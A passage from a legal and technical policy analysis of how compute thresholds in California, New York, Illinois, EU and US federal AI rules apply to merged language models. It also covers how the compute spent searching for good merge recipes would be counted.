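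SB 1047 instead made the original developer partly responsible for derivatives. Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that it wouldn't produce a covered model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to protect the model, and the derivatives it controlled, against unsafe modification. The original developer was best able to test the model before release, though it couldn't have foreseen every merge.

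The rule applied only when a parent model was already covered, and neither A, at 9.5×10^25, nor B, at 9.2×10^25, was covered. The definition also had no equivalent of SB 53's sentence about adding the stages of training, so M's status would have depended on the words "trained using" alone.

The fine-tuning threshold was a fixed amount of compute, unlike the EU's one-third criterion, so it equaled 30% of the training compute of a 10^26 FLOP base model but only 3% for a 10^27 FLOP model. SB 53 has neither a fine-tuning threshold nor a category for derivatives. Dropping them simplified the law but removed the only provision that clearly covered a merge of large open models.

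### New York and Illinois

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), New York's RAISE Act originally counted a model as a frontier model if its developer produced it by distilling another frontier model and the compute cost more than $5 million. If training a teacher took 2×10^26 FLOP and cost $140 million, training a student with 10^25 FLOP at the same prices would cost about $7 million. The student would have been a frontier model despite using a tenth of the ordinary compute threshold. A merge of the same teacher with another model would not have qualified under this rule, because averaging isn't distillation and costs almost nothing.

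New York then repealed that text and replaced it with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment, Senate Bill S8828, as aligning the law more closely with SB 53. The definitions of frontier model and frontier developer in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word, and the distillation rule is gone. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

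New York's law could treat some merges differently from SB 53. It defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", while SB 53's own definitions don't cover "person". If two companies agreed to each train a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and merge the two, New York could treat them as one person who had used 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Someone who downloads two published models without contacting their developers isn't acting in concert with them.

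New York has also authorized an office in its Department of Financial Services to adopt rules implementing the Act. That office could explain how to count a shared ancestor or several original runs without new legislation. It probably couldn't make the stranger a frontier developer, because that would contradict the statutory definition.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same sentence about the original training run and later modifications. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the sentence remained in the enacted version. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan in July 2026, has nearly the same sentence but refers to "substantial" modification.

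The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed text that predates the final act, defines a frontier developer more loosely than SB 53 does. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, and it omits SB 53's words "the person has used". If the final act has the same wording, Curl's reading is easier to defend in Illinois, because one could argue that the cumulative total must meet the specifications, whoever supplied it. Airbnb would then be more likely to count as a frontier developer. The stranger who only averages weights would still have a good defence, because they haven't trained anything. Illinois's definition of a person also includes groups acting in concert.

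### The Department of Technology's review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's page for tracking the report, listed no report as filed.

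The department can recommend changes to the definitions, but the Legislature has to enact them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

The department must consider public comments and similar thresholds elsewhere. It must also consider whether people can tell early whether a definition covers them, whether that is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must follow a federal definition as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

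The new-training-only count does best on early warning and simplicity, and the largest-parent count is almost as simple. But both have loopholes that conflict with the department's main task of keeping the definition focused on frontier models. Counting each operation once avoids those loopholes. A laboratory that plans its own branches can calculate the total before it starts, but someone working with downloaded models often can't.

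All the counts are hard for outsiders to verify, because weights alone don't reveal training compute. Subdivision (h) makes this harder, because an outsider must also establish who performed each part of the training. Requiring the transparency report to state the compute and name the parent models would help with both problems.

The department could recommend a sentence stating that if a model has several predecessors, every training run behind it counts once. This would settle how to count compute from unrelated parent models and make little difference to anyone else. Changing subdivision (h) would be more controversial. The department must keep the definition of "frontier developer" aimed at developers "who are themselves at the frontier". That requirement is close to Curl's proposed limit and supports exempting hobbyists, but it gives less reason to exempt an AI company that merges open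 models to compete with the leading laboratories.

### The recommendations of November 2026

A separate review might have dealt with the definitions sooner. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state officials and outside experts to propose stronger safeguards by 16 November, including a possible emergency shutoff for dangerous models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He released the proposals on 18 November. His announcement, published in Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), covers state safety standards with independent testing, wider incident reporting with emergency shutdowns, and limits on AI systems that design their successors.

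Neither the announcement nor the longer list in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* includes a change to the definition of a frontier model or a rule on merging. The closest item would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which is different from training compute.

Some of the proposals could nevertheless affect merged models. The announcement calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", and a law that broad could cover a company that merges models, regardless of how much training compute it used. The shutdown power would be harder to apply, because a laboratory can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights that others have downloaded and averaged. The proposals need legislation to take effect, and California's legislators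 can introduce new bills from 7 December.

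## Federal reporting thresholds in the United States

No federal rule now in force appears to impose duties on developers for training a model above a compute threshold. Between 2023 and 2025, the federal government wrote three texts with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 applied it to a finished model, a proposed reporting rule to a single training run, and an export control to a set of weights. The difference matters because merging produces a new model and new weights without a new training run.

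The table shows how these texts and the 2026 executive order apply to four models. The base model took 8×10^25 FLOP to train, and fine-tuning added 1.5×10^25 for copy A and 1.2×10^25 for copy B. The fourth model, M, is the average of A and B, and its total is 1.07×10^26 FLOP if each operation counts once.

| Text | What it applies to | A laboratory trains the base, A and B, then merges | A stranger merges published copies of A and B |
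|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models | Report, if both parents' training counts | The same, but only if the stranger is a company |
| Proposed reporting rule (2024) | Training runs | Probably no report | No report |
| Export control (2025) | Unpublished weights | Licence to send M abroad, if both parents' training counts | No licence |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Cyber capabilities | Voluntary review, depending on test results | Voluntary review, depending on test results |

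### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons.

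Section 4.2(b) let the Commerce Department set the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the reporting duty covered "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. This wording doesn't mention fine-tuning or derivative models, and it lacks a term like "cumulative", which the EU's AI Act uses.

The best reading still includes the parents' training. The words "was trained" don't specify who did the training or in how many stages, and M's weights exist only because of the earlier runs. If a company could argue that nobody trained M, a laboratory could again escape its duties by averaging two checkpoints. The phrase "a quantity of computing power" also suggests an amount that someone used, which favours counting the base model once.

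The order required only companies to report on their models. Its rule for large computing clusters covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", so the omission of individuals from the model rule looks deliberate. A hobbyist who made M would not have had to report it. A company that made M from downloaded parents might have had to, because the order, unlike California's SB 53, didn't require the company's own training to exceed the threshold.

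The definition of a dual-use model also included any model that "could be easily modified" to perform well at the dangerous tasks. Averaging a general model with a specialised one is an easy modification, so a parent model could have met this part of the definition because of merges that other people might make. A still wouldn't have been reportable under the interim threshold, since its own total was only 9.5×10^25.

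For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the interim threshold was 10^23 operations. A merge could have moved a model out of this category. Suppose a base model takes 10^23 FLOP to train on text, and someone fine-tunes one copy on DNA with 2×10^23 FLOP. Two-thirds of that copy's training compute used biological data, so the lower threshold would apply and the copy would exceed it. If someone then averages it with another copy fine-tuned on text with 2×10^23 FLOP, the biological share falls to 40%. The merged model would probably have been subject only to the 10^26 threshold, even if it kept most of the biological ability.

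The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented machines to train a model requiring more than 10^26 operations. Renting a machine only to average A and B wouldn't have triggered a report, because averaging isn't training and requires almost no compute.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

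### The proposed reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls, began collecting the reports through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have made the reports quarterly. A person or organisation would have had to notify BIS after conducting "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, or when planning one within six months. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as is standard in estimates of training compute.

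The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including pre-training and fine-tuning. Merging by averaging weights uses no data, so it would not have counted as a training run. The stranger who made M from published parents would therefore have had no duty to notify BIS, even though the proposal covered individuals as well as companies.

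The laboratory that trained the whole family would probably have had no duty to report either. Each of its three runs was below the threshold. Because the definition includes both pre-training and fine-tuning, BIS might have treated all of A's training as one run, but that totals only 9.5×10^25. The total exceeds 10^26 only if the fine-tuning of both A and B counts as part of the same run. That reading is strained, because the definition describes a process by which "an AI model" learns, and no single model learned from the data in both branches.

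Replacing "any model" with "any AI model training run" would thus have removed M from the reporting system. BIS presented its wording as an update to the order's technical conditions and did not discuss merged models. The new wording had a practical advantage, because BIS wanted six months' warning and a company can give notice of a planned run. But it would also have made reporting easier to avoid by dividing a run.

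Two other provisions would have reduced the gap. One required notice from anyone who acquired or developed a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and sufficiently fast connections between its machines. At that speed, with the chips reaching 40% of their peak, pre-training the base model would take

8×10^25 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2×10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

A laboratory that trained the base model any faster on its own chips, at the same efficiency, would therefore probably have had to report the cluster. A laboratory with a cluster half as fast could have done the same training in 46 days without reporting it.

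Under the other provision, after a company filed a notification, BIS would send it questions about its activities in "training, developing, or producing" dual-use foundation models, and the company would have 30 days to answer. "Producing" is broad enough to include merging. If a laboratory reported a run of 2×10^26 FLOP and was also merging fine-tuned copies of the resulting model, BIS could have asked about the merges, even though they wouldn't have required a notification by themselves.

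BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters in 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It accepted comments until 11 October 2024 but doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. The rescission of Executive Order 14110 three months later removed the instruction behind the proposal but didn't change the Defense Production Act, which BIS had cited as its authority to collect the information. A later administration could therefore propose the rule again.

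### The export control on weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, with exceptions for some recipients. A closed model is one whose developer hasn't published the weights. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May. BIS was concerned that anyone who stole a model's weights could copy them and send them anywhere at once.

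The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It applied to the weights, whether or not the exporter had trained the model. If the laboratory kept all its weights private and each operation counted once, it would have needed a licence to export M but not A or B.

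The rule also applied to some weights made outside the United States with controlled American chips. A note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, extends this part to weights modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, can change a model's weights with little compute and no further training. Merging can do the same, so "other techniques" probably includes it. Otherwise, someone abroad could have averaged a controlled model with another on an ordinary computer and argued that controlled chips hadn't produced the result.

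**Models built from published weights.** BIS didn't require a licence for models with published weights. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review explains that this exemption extended to models derived from them, unless the additional training exceeded a limit:

limit = the larger of 2.5×10^25 and 0.25 × C_open

C_open is the number of operations used to train the most advanced model with published weights. The fixed figure is larger until C_open reaches 10^26. If someone published a model trained with 4×10^26 operations, the limit would rise to 10^26.

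Merging published models without further training adds zero operations, so the merged model would have been exempt no matter how much compute went into training its parents. BIS had in effect adopted the new-training-only count for these models. Despite its loopholes, that count makes sense for an export control, because anyone abroad could download the same parents and average them.

The answer is less clear if the laboratory publishes only the base model, at 8×10^25 FLOP, and no published model is more advanced. A quarter of the base model's compute is 2×10^25, so the higher fixed limit of 2.5×10^25 applies. The fine-tuning for A and for B is below that limit in each case. If both rounds count towards M, however, its additional training comes to 2.7×10^25, so it loses the exemption, and its total exceeds 10^26. Merging two models that the laboratory could export freely would then have produced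 one that needed a licence. The argument for counting both rounds is that M contains the results of both.

The National Law Review summary also describes an exemption for any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If another company had published a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, M would have been exempt even if the base model were counted twice, for a total of 1.87×10^26 FLOP. The threshold would therefore have risen as companies published more advanced models, without a new decision by BIS.

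**Fine-tuning in foreign data centres.** The 25% figure also appears in the conditions for approved data-centre operators. Without permission, they couldn't train a controlled model outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. They could fine-tune one outside those places if this took no more than 25% of the original model's training operations. For a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, the limit would be 5×10^25 FLOP.

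Averaging involves no fine-tuning, so it would have been well within this limit, although the security rules for storing controlled weights would still have applied to the result. The condition has no method for adding up fine-tuning compute across separate copies. An operator could have fine-tuned four copies with 5×10^25 FLOP each and averaged them, using as much compute for the new training as the original model had taken. BIS might have objected that the four copies were one project, but the text in AGORA's copy offers little support for that objection.

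In May 2025, before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Federal Register (2025) lists a planned action titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which shows that BIS intended to rescind the rule formally, but not that it did. Until BIS publishes the notice, the text could remain in the regulations without being enforced.

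### The voluntary system of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It asks companies to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days, and that the order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements.

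The order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and the results determine which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service lists the National Security Agency as the lead agency for this work, which was due by 1 August 2026.

This approach makes the choice between compute counts irrelevant. M would qualify if it performed well enough in the tests, even if neither parent did. An average of two models trained with large amounts of compute would not qualify if it performed badly. But people who merge models can't run classified tests themselves, so they may not know whether a model qualifies. They can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers refuse or the criteria are too narrow. Someone who merges downloaded models at home seems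 even less likely to volunteer than a major developer.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order doesn't depend on a compute threshold, so it could in principle apply to a merged model too.

### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, Representative Trahan's bill of July 2026, would bring back a compute definition. Its wording closely follows California's, so M's total under the most natural reading would again be 1.07×10^26.

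The bill refers to "substantial" rather than "material" modifications, which could matter if a court had to decide whether merging is itself a modification. "Substantial" may suggest a large amount of work, and averaging takes almost none. But averaging can change the weights greatly, and the size of that change seems a more sensible measure in a law about what models can do.

The Congressional Research Service describes two other proposals. It says that the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and that a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out transparency rules and security tests for frontier models. Neither description includes a compute threshold or a rule for derivative models.

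## Compute spent on searching for a good merge

Averaging two models takes almost no compute, but the result can be poor if the proportions are wrong. A program can search for good proportions by building hundreds or thousands of candidate merges, testing each one and keeping the best. This search takes far more compute than the final merge. Nearly all of that compute is inference, which leaves each candidate's weights unchanged, so it is unclear whether the law should treat it as training.

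### How an evolutionary search works

An evolutionary algorithm improves a set of candidates by repeatedly varying them and selecting the best. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, applied this method to merging at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Their search had five steps:

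1. The program proposes a small group of merge recipes. Each recipe has six numbers, two for each parent. One sets how strongly the parent's changes to the base model count, and the other sets what share of those changes to keep.
2. It builds a merged model from each recipe.
3. Each merged model answers the same 1,069 problems.
4. The program scores each model by its share of right answers. An answer must be correct and in Japanese.
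5. The program moves its next proposals towards the recipes that scored best, then starts again.

The search ended after 1,000 candidates, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. For six numbers, their settings give groups of 4 + ⌊3 ln 6⌋ = 9 candidates, so the program repeated its steps about 111 times.

None of these steps computes a gradient, yet the scores determine the final weights. The three strengths in the winning recipe added up to nearly 2, whereas in an ordinary average they would add up to 1, so a person choosing by intuition might never have tried it. On 250 separate problems, the winning recipe got 52.0% right, compared with 35.2% for the same merging method with commonly used settings.

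Akiba and colleagues also searched for the best way to pass text through the layers of two models, skipping some layers and alternating between the models. This search ran for 100 rounds of 128 candidates each, or 12,800 in all, and used problems in batches of 200.

### The compute of a search

Suppose a search tests N candidates with P parameters each on K problems, and a problem takes L tokens to read and answer. At the usual 2P FLOP per token for inference,

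search compute ≈ 2P × N × K × L

For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 candidates, 1,000 problems and 500 tokens per problem, this gives

2 × (7×10^9) × 1,000 × 1,000 × 500 = 7×10^18 FLOP

Training a model of the same size on 2 trillion tokens takes

6 × (7×10^9) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^22 FLOP

The search therefore adds about 0.008%. Building the candidates adds much less, since a thousand averages of two parents, at 3P FLOP each, take about 2×10^13 FLOP.

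*MERGE³* estimates that scoring Sakana's 1,000 candidates took about 4×10^18 FLOP, which would imply roughly 270 tokens per problem. The layer search probably took more. If each candidate had 10 billion parameters and answered one batch of problems at 500 tokens per problem, the layer search used about 2.6×10^19 FLOP, or 0.03% of the training figure above.

More generally, let S be the number of tokens that all the candidates process together, and D the number of training tokens. If the candidates are as large as the trained model,

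search compute / training compute = 2PS / 6PD = S / 3D

Search therefore reaches a third of the training compute only when it processes as many tokens as training did. With 2 trillion training tokens and 500,000 tokens per candidate, that would take four million candidates. Under the European Commission's one-third criterion, search alone would make a modifier a provider only if it counted as part of the modification and processed more tokens than the original developer used for training.

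Larger candidates use more compute per token, so 10-billion-parameter candidates would reach a third of a 7-billion-parameter model's training compute after processing 70% as many tokens as 7-billion-parameter candidates. Longer answers also increase the compute used. If each problem took 20,000 tokens because the model reasoned at length, the standard search of 1,000 candidates would take 2.8×10^20 FLOP, or 0.33% of the training compute.

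These shares are much smaller than the Commission's 30% margin of error, so search compute will hardly ever decide whether a merged model exceeds a threshold. But search can use much more compute than some fine-tuning. Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned the parent models on the same 1,069 problems, in three passes. At equal token counts, the search took (2 × 1,000) / (6 × 3) ≈ 111 times as much compute as one full fine-tuning run.

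Chip time gives a poor estimate of search compute. *MERGE³* estimates that scoring 1,000 candidates on 1,000 problems each would take 62 days on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At 4×10^18 FLOP in total, the card would average about 7.5×10^11 FLOP per second, less than 1% of its peak speed, because it spends most of its time moving weights through memory to generate tokens one at a time. A developer who assumed half the peak speed, as the Commission does in its training examples, would overstate the search compute more than fiftyfold.

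### Cheaper searches

According to *Model Merging*, evolutionary search takes a lot of compute because it tests models repeatedly. *MERGE³* therefore tests each candidate on only 20 to 100 problems and predicts its results on the rest. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations that estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The parent models answer the full set of problems once. *MERGE³* then assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted mixture of its parents' abilities, and estimates how the candidate would do on the problems it wasn't given.

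The table compares this with the full search. The times and accuracy figures come from *MERGE³*, and the compute figures come from the formula above, with 500 tokens per problem.

| Candidates | Problems per candidate | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7×10^18 | 62 days | 0.49 |
| 175 | 100 | 1.2×10^17 | 21 hours | 0.42 |
| 175 | 50 | 6.1×10^16 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 0.38 |
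| 175 | 20 | 2.5×10^16 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 0.34 |

The savings come with a loss of accuracy. The last row works out at about 3.5 minutes per candidate, which is the time that *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization* (2025) says *MERGE³* still needs. That paper presents a small model, trained on the recorded scores of many merges, that predicts a merge's score from its settings. People comparing search methods can use it instead of running a language model to test each merge.

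Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of parents grows. With ten possible values for each parent's share, two parents give 100 combinations and eight give 100 million. Other methods therefore test fewer candidates. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to choose the most promising recipe to test next, and Song and Zheng report that it gives competitive merges with markedly fewer tests than evolutionary search. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains two small neural networks on earlier recipes, so that one learns to turn poor recipes into better ones. The best merges from each round become the parents for the next.

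A search can also be done on a smaller model. In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small and large models from the same family on the same tasks, searched for the best merging proportions on the small models, and used them to merge the large ones. In the Qwen3 family, the rankings of various recipes on models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Testing the smaller model takes 15% as much compute for the same number of tokens. The paper reports searches up to 20 times faster on language models.

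Some methods use gradients to adjust the merging proportions instead of the individual weights. *CoMerge* (2026) sets 1,445 proportions for a merge of five models with 8 billion parameters each. This took 38.3 minutes on one data-centre chip, not counting the time to generate the training data or evaluate the results.

### Search under the EU guidelines

The European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the tests in an evolutionary search seem to qualify. The nearest comparison is private synthetic data, where discarded samples also count. A search likewise needs the 999 rejected candidates to find the best one. These candidates arguably contribute more than discarded samples do, because their scores also influence what the program tries next.

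A comparison with fine-tuning gives another reason to count the search. Akiba and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same problems they used for the search, and the best one scored 43.2%, below the merge the search found. The search also took 111 times as much compute as the fine-tuning, so it would be strange to count the fine-tuning but not the search.

A provider could reply that every test in the search is a model evaluation, which the guidelines list as an example of the "purely diagnostic processes" they exempt. The guidelines also exempt failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards the results, and a search discards all but one of its candidates. Developers of ordinary models often test several checkpoints and release the best. If selection alone made a test count, they would have to include much of their routine evaluation.

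The case for counting automated search is stronger. The diagnostic exemption covers only processes that don't enhance the model's capabilities, and a search is meant to enhance them. The exemption for failed experiments covers only compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", but an automated search program uses the scores directly, so no person needs to learn anything between rounds. The point about checkpoints is fair, but the same reasoning could apply to a program that selects checkpoints automatically, and the amount of compute is usually small there too.

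Sakana's project shows which compute would count. Akiba and colleagues chose their merging method after preliminary experiments. The compute for those experiments is probably exempt because they taught the researchers something about merging in general. The 1,000 trials should count because they determined the weights. The final test on 250 separate problems was diagnostic because it came after the choice of weights and couldn't affect it. All three involved running models on problems and checking the answers, so the distinction depends on how the researchers used the results.

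Search compute probably doesn't count towards the lower EU figure, 10^23 FLOP, because testing a merge doesn't directly update any parameters. The argument for counting it is that repeatedly changing every weight in a model, testing the changes and keeping the best until the model worked would plainly be training, even without gradients, and merge search does the same with six numbers instead of 7 billion. Counting search compute would make little practical difference, because the standard search takes only 0.007% of 10^23 FLOP.

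**Gradient-based methods.** The gradient steps in a method like *CoMerge* are easier to classify because each one changes the proportions, and therefore the merged weights, so it contributes directly to parameter updates. These steps would count toward both EU thresholds, and even under the new-training-only count.

**Helper models.** The guidelines exempt the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Training the small networks in *EvoGM* is probably exempt, but testing the merges they propose is not. *αTransfer* is harder to classify because it runs its tests on a model whose weights never enter the final merge. The closest parallel is distillation, where the teacher's training is exempt but the compute used to generate its answers probably counts. By that analogy, a provider would exclude the fine-tuning of the small models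 and count the tests.

### Search under California's SB 53

SB 53 has no general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities and no list of exemptions, but its compute total includes computing "for" any material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. If merging is such a modification, the total could include the compute used to find the right proportions.

The law's mention of reinforcement learning as a modification supports this reading, because reinforcement learning also generates answers through inference and uses their scores to improve the model.

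The word "applies", however, supports excluding the tests of rejected merges. A laboratory that tests 1,000 merges and releases one has applied only one modification to its model. On that reading, at most the tests of the winning merge would count, which is a thousandth of the search. A court could also exclude those tests, because subdivision (i) begins with the computing power used to train the model, and testing a finished candidate isn't training in the ordinary sense.

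The law's definition of a model weight doesn't settle whether searching for a merge counts as training. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition, which describes a model weight as a number that "is adjusted through training". One could argue that the search must be training because the merge it produces has new weights. But the parents' training had already adjusted the numbers that went into the merge, and that may be enough to satisfy the definition.

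The comparison with reinforcement learning makes the argument for counting search compute slightly more persuasive, though it is weaker than in the EU. Whether search compute counts makes no difference to someone who merges downloaded models. Under subdivision (h), that person's own training compute would have to exceed 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 14 million searches of the standard size.

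New York and Illinois use the same list of modifications, so the same arguments apply. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act refers to "substantial" modifications, and a merge found through a long search is easier to call substantial than one made by a single average.

The Department of Technology's criteria for reviewing the definitions include simplicity and outside verification, which both favour leaving search compute out of the count. The final weights don't show how many merge recipes their maker tried, so only the maker's records could prove how much compute the search took.

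### Search under the federal texts

Executive Order 14110 covered models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and had no equivalent of the EU's rule on synthetic data. Under the ordinary meaning of training, the tests used to search for a good merge would probably not count, although the government could have argued that they functioned as training because they determined the weights.

A plain average of models' weights wasn't a training run under the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of 2024, because it doesn't learn from data. Adding a search could have turned the merge into a training run, because a search uses data: the final weights depend on how the candidate merges answered a set of problems with known solutions.

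A company might have objected that the search program learned, while each model stayed fixed during its test. This is true of a single candidate but less convincing for the whole process, since later candidates improve in response to the data. Either way, the company wouldn't have had to report the search, because 7×10^18 operations is far below the 10^26 threshold.

Even if search had counted as additional training under the January 2025 export control, it wouldn't realistically have reached the limit for models built from published weights, which was at least 2.5×10^25 operations. The 2026 voluntary system depends on tests of cyber capabilities, so the amount of search compute is irrelevant. The purpose of the search may matter, however, because a search that scored candidates on hacking problems could produce a merge that qualifies for review when a plain average of the same parents would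 not.

### Automated search and trial by hand

Many people choose a merge by trying several. Suppose someone averages two models of 7 billion parameters in nine proportions, giving the second model 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then tests each result on 1,000 problems and keeps the best. At 500 tokens per problem, the testing takes 6.3×10^16 FLOP. A short script could build and test the same nine merges with the same operations, so there is no reason to count the compute differently when the search is automated.

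The Commission's phrase about lessons learnt by humans is the only wording in these texts that might separate a person's search from a script's. Read literally, it could exempt the person's compute, because the person learned from nine scores which merge was best, while the script's compute would count. But the person releases one of the merges they tested, so the compute contributed to selecting that model as well as to what the person learned. The phrase makes more sense if it covers only knowledge that people carry over to other work, such as a finding that one merging method usually beats another.

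People often combine the two approaches. *Mergenetic* (2025), a software library from the *MERGE³* team, lets a user choose the merging method, the search algorithm and the tests, then runs the search on a single graphics card. The user can look at the results, narrow the range of proportions and run it again. If a rule counted only automated selection, someone would have to decide which parts of this process were automatic.

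Public rankings make the boundary even less clear. *MERGE³* reported in 2025 that about 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, were merges. A hobbyist can merge two high-ranking merges, and somebody else can do the same with the result. Together, these people carry out an evolutionary search, like the program in *EvoGM* that uses each round's best merges as parents for the next. No single person runs all the tests or could add up their compute. A workable rule would count only the tests that the person or company making the merge ran or paid for.

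A better rule would depend on whether the test results helped determine the released weights, regardless of whether a person or a program read the scores. It could ignore search compute below 1% of the parents' training compute, so that people need not record every trial. By the formula S / 3D, a search on models of equal size reaches 1% when it processes 3% as many tokens as training did. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, that is 60 billion tokens, or 120 searches of the standard size. Hobbyists would almost never reach this threshold, but a laboratory that tested very large numbers of merges with long answers might.

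## Whether a merged model performs like one trained with its parents' combined compute

Compute thresholds assume that more training makes a model more capable, so a count for merged models helps a regulator only if it roughly predicts what those models can do. Suppose two developers each train a model with C FLOP, and someone merges them. A fair test would compare the merged model with two single models of the same size, trained on similar data, one with C FLOP and one with 2C. If the merged model performs like the one trained with C, the largest parent's compute is the best count, and if it performs like the one trained with 2C, the sum of the parents' compute is. If it performs worse than both, any count that includes the parents' training overstates its capability.

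For A and B, which share a base, the comparison would need single models trained with 9.5×10^24 FLOP (the largest-parent count), 1.07×10^25 (each operation counted once) and 1.87×10^25 (the summed count). On Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curve, loss is only 0.6% lower at 1.07×10^25 FLOP than at 9.5×10^24, but 3.3% lower at 1.87×10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos put the smallest improvement distinguishable from random variation at about 2%. An experiment could therefore test the summed count, but could hardly distinguish between the other two.

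Few studies come close to this design. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan et al., 2022) compares averaged models with a single model trained with the same total compute. Most other studies compare a merged model only with its parents or their base. That can show whether the merged model beats one trained with C, but not whether it matches one trained with 2C.

### Fine-tuned versions of one base

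The largest body of evidence comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine subjects in mathematics, science and programming, which gave nine experts at each size. They then tested 10,866 merges. The average loss L followed the formula

L = L* + B·N^(−β) + A·N^(−γ) / (k + b)

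where N is the model's size, k is the number of experts merged, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms are a floor that depends only on the model's size. The last term shrinks as more experts join the merge.

The researchers explain the shape by splitting each expert's change to the base weights into a part that all the experts share and a part of its own. Averaging k experts keeps the shared part and reduces the variance of the individual parts by a factor of k. The loss curves upwards around the shared part, so the extra loss falls in the same proportion. Averaging therefore removes differences between the experts rather than adding up what each of them learned.

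Going from one expert to nine lowered the average loss by 9.5% at 0.5 billion parameters and by 12.8% at 32 billion. This appears to support the summed count, which gives nine lightly fine-tuned copies about nine times the base model's compute. Kaplan and colleagues' curve predicts a 10.4% lower loss for nine times the compute.

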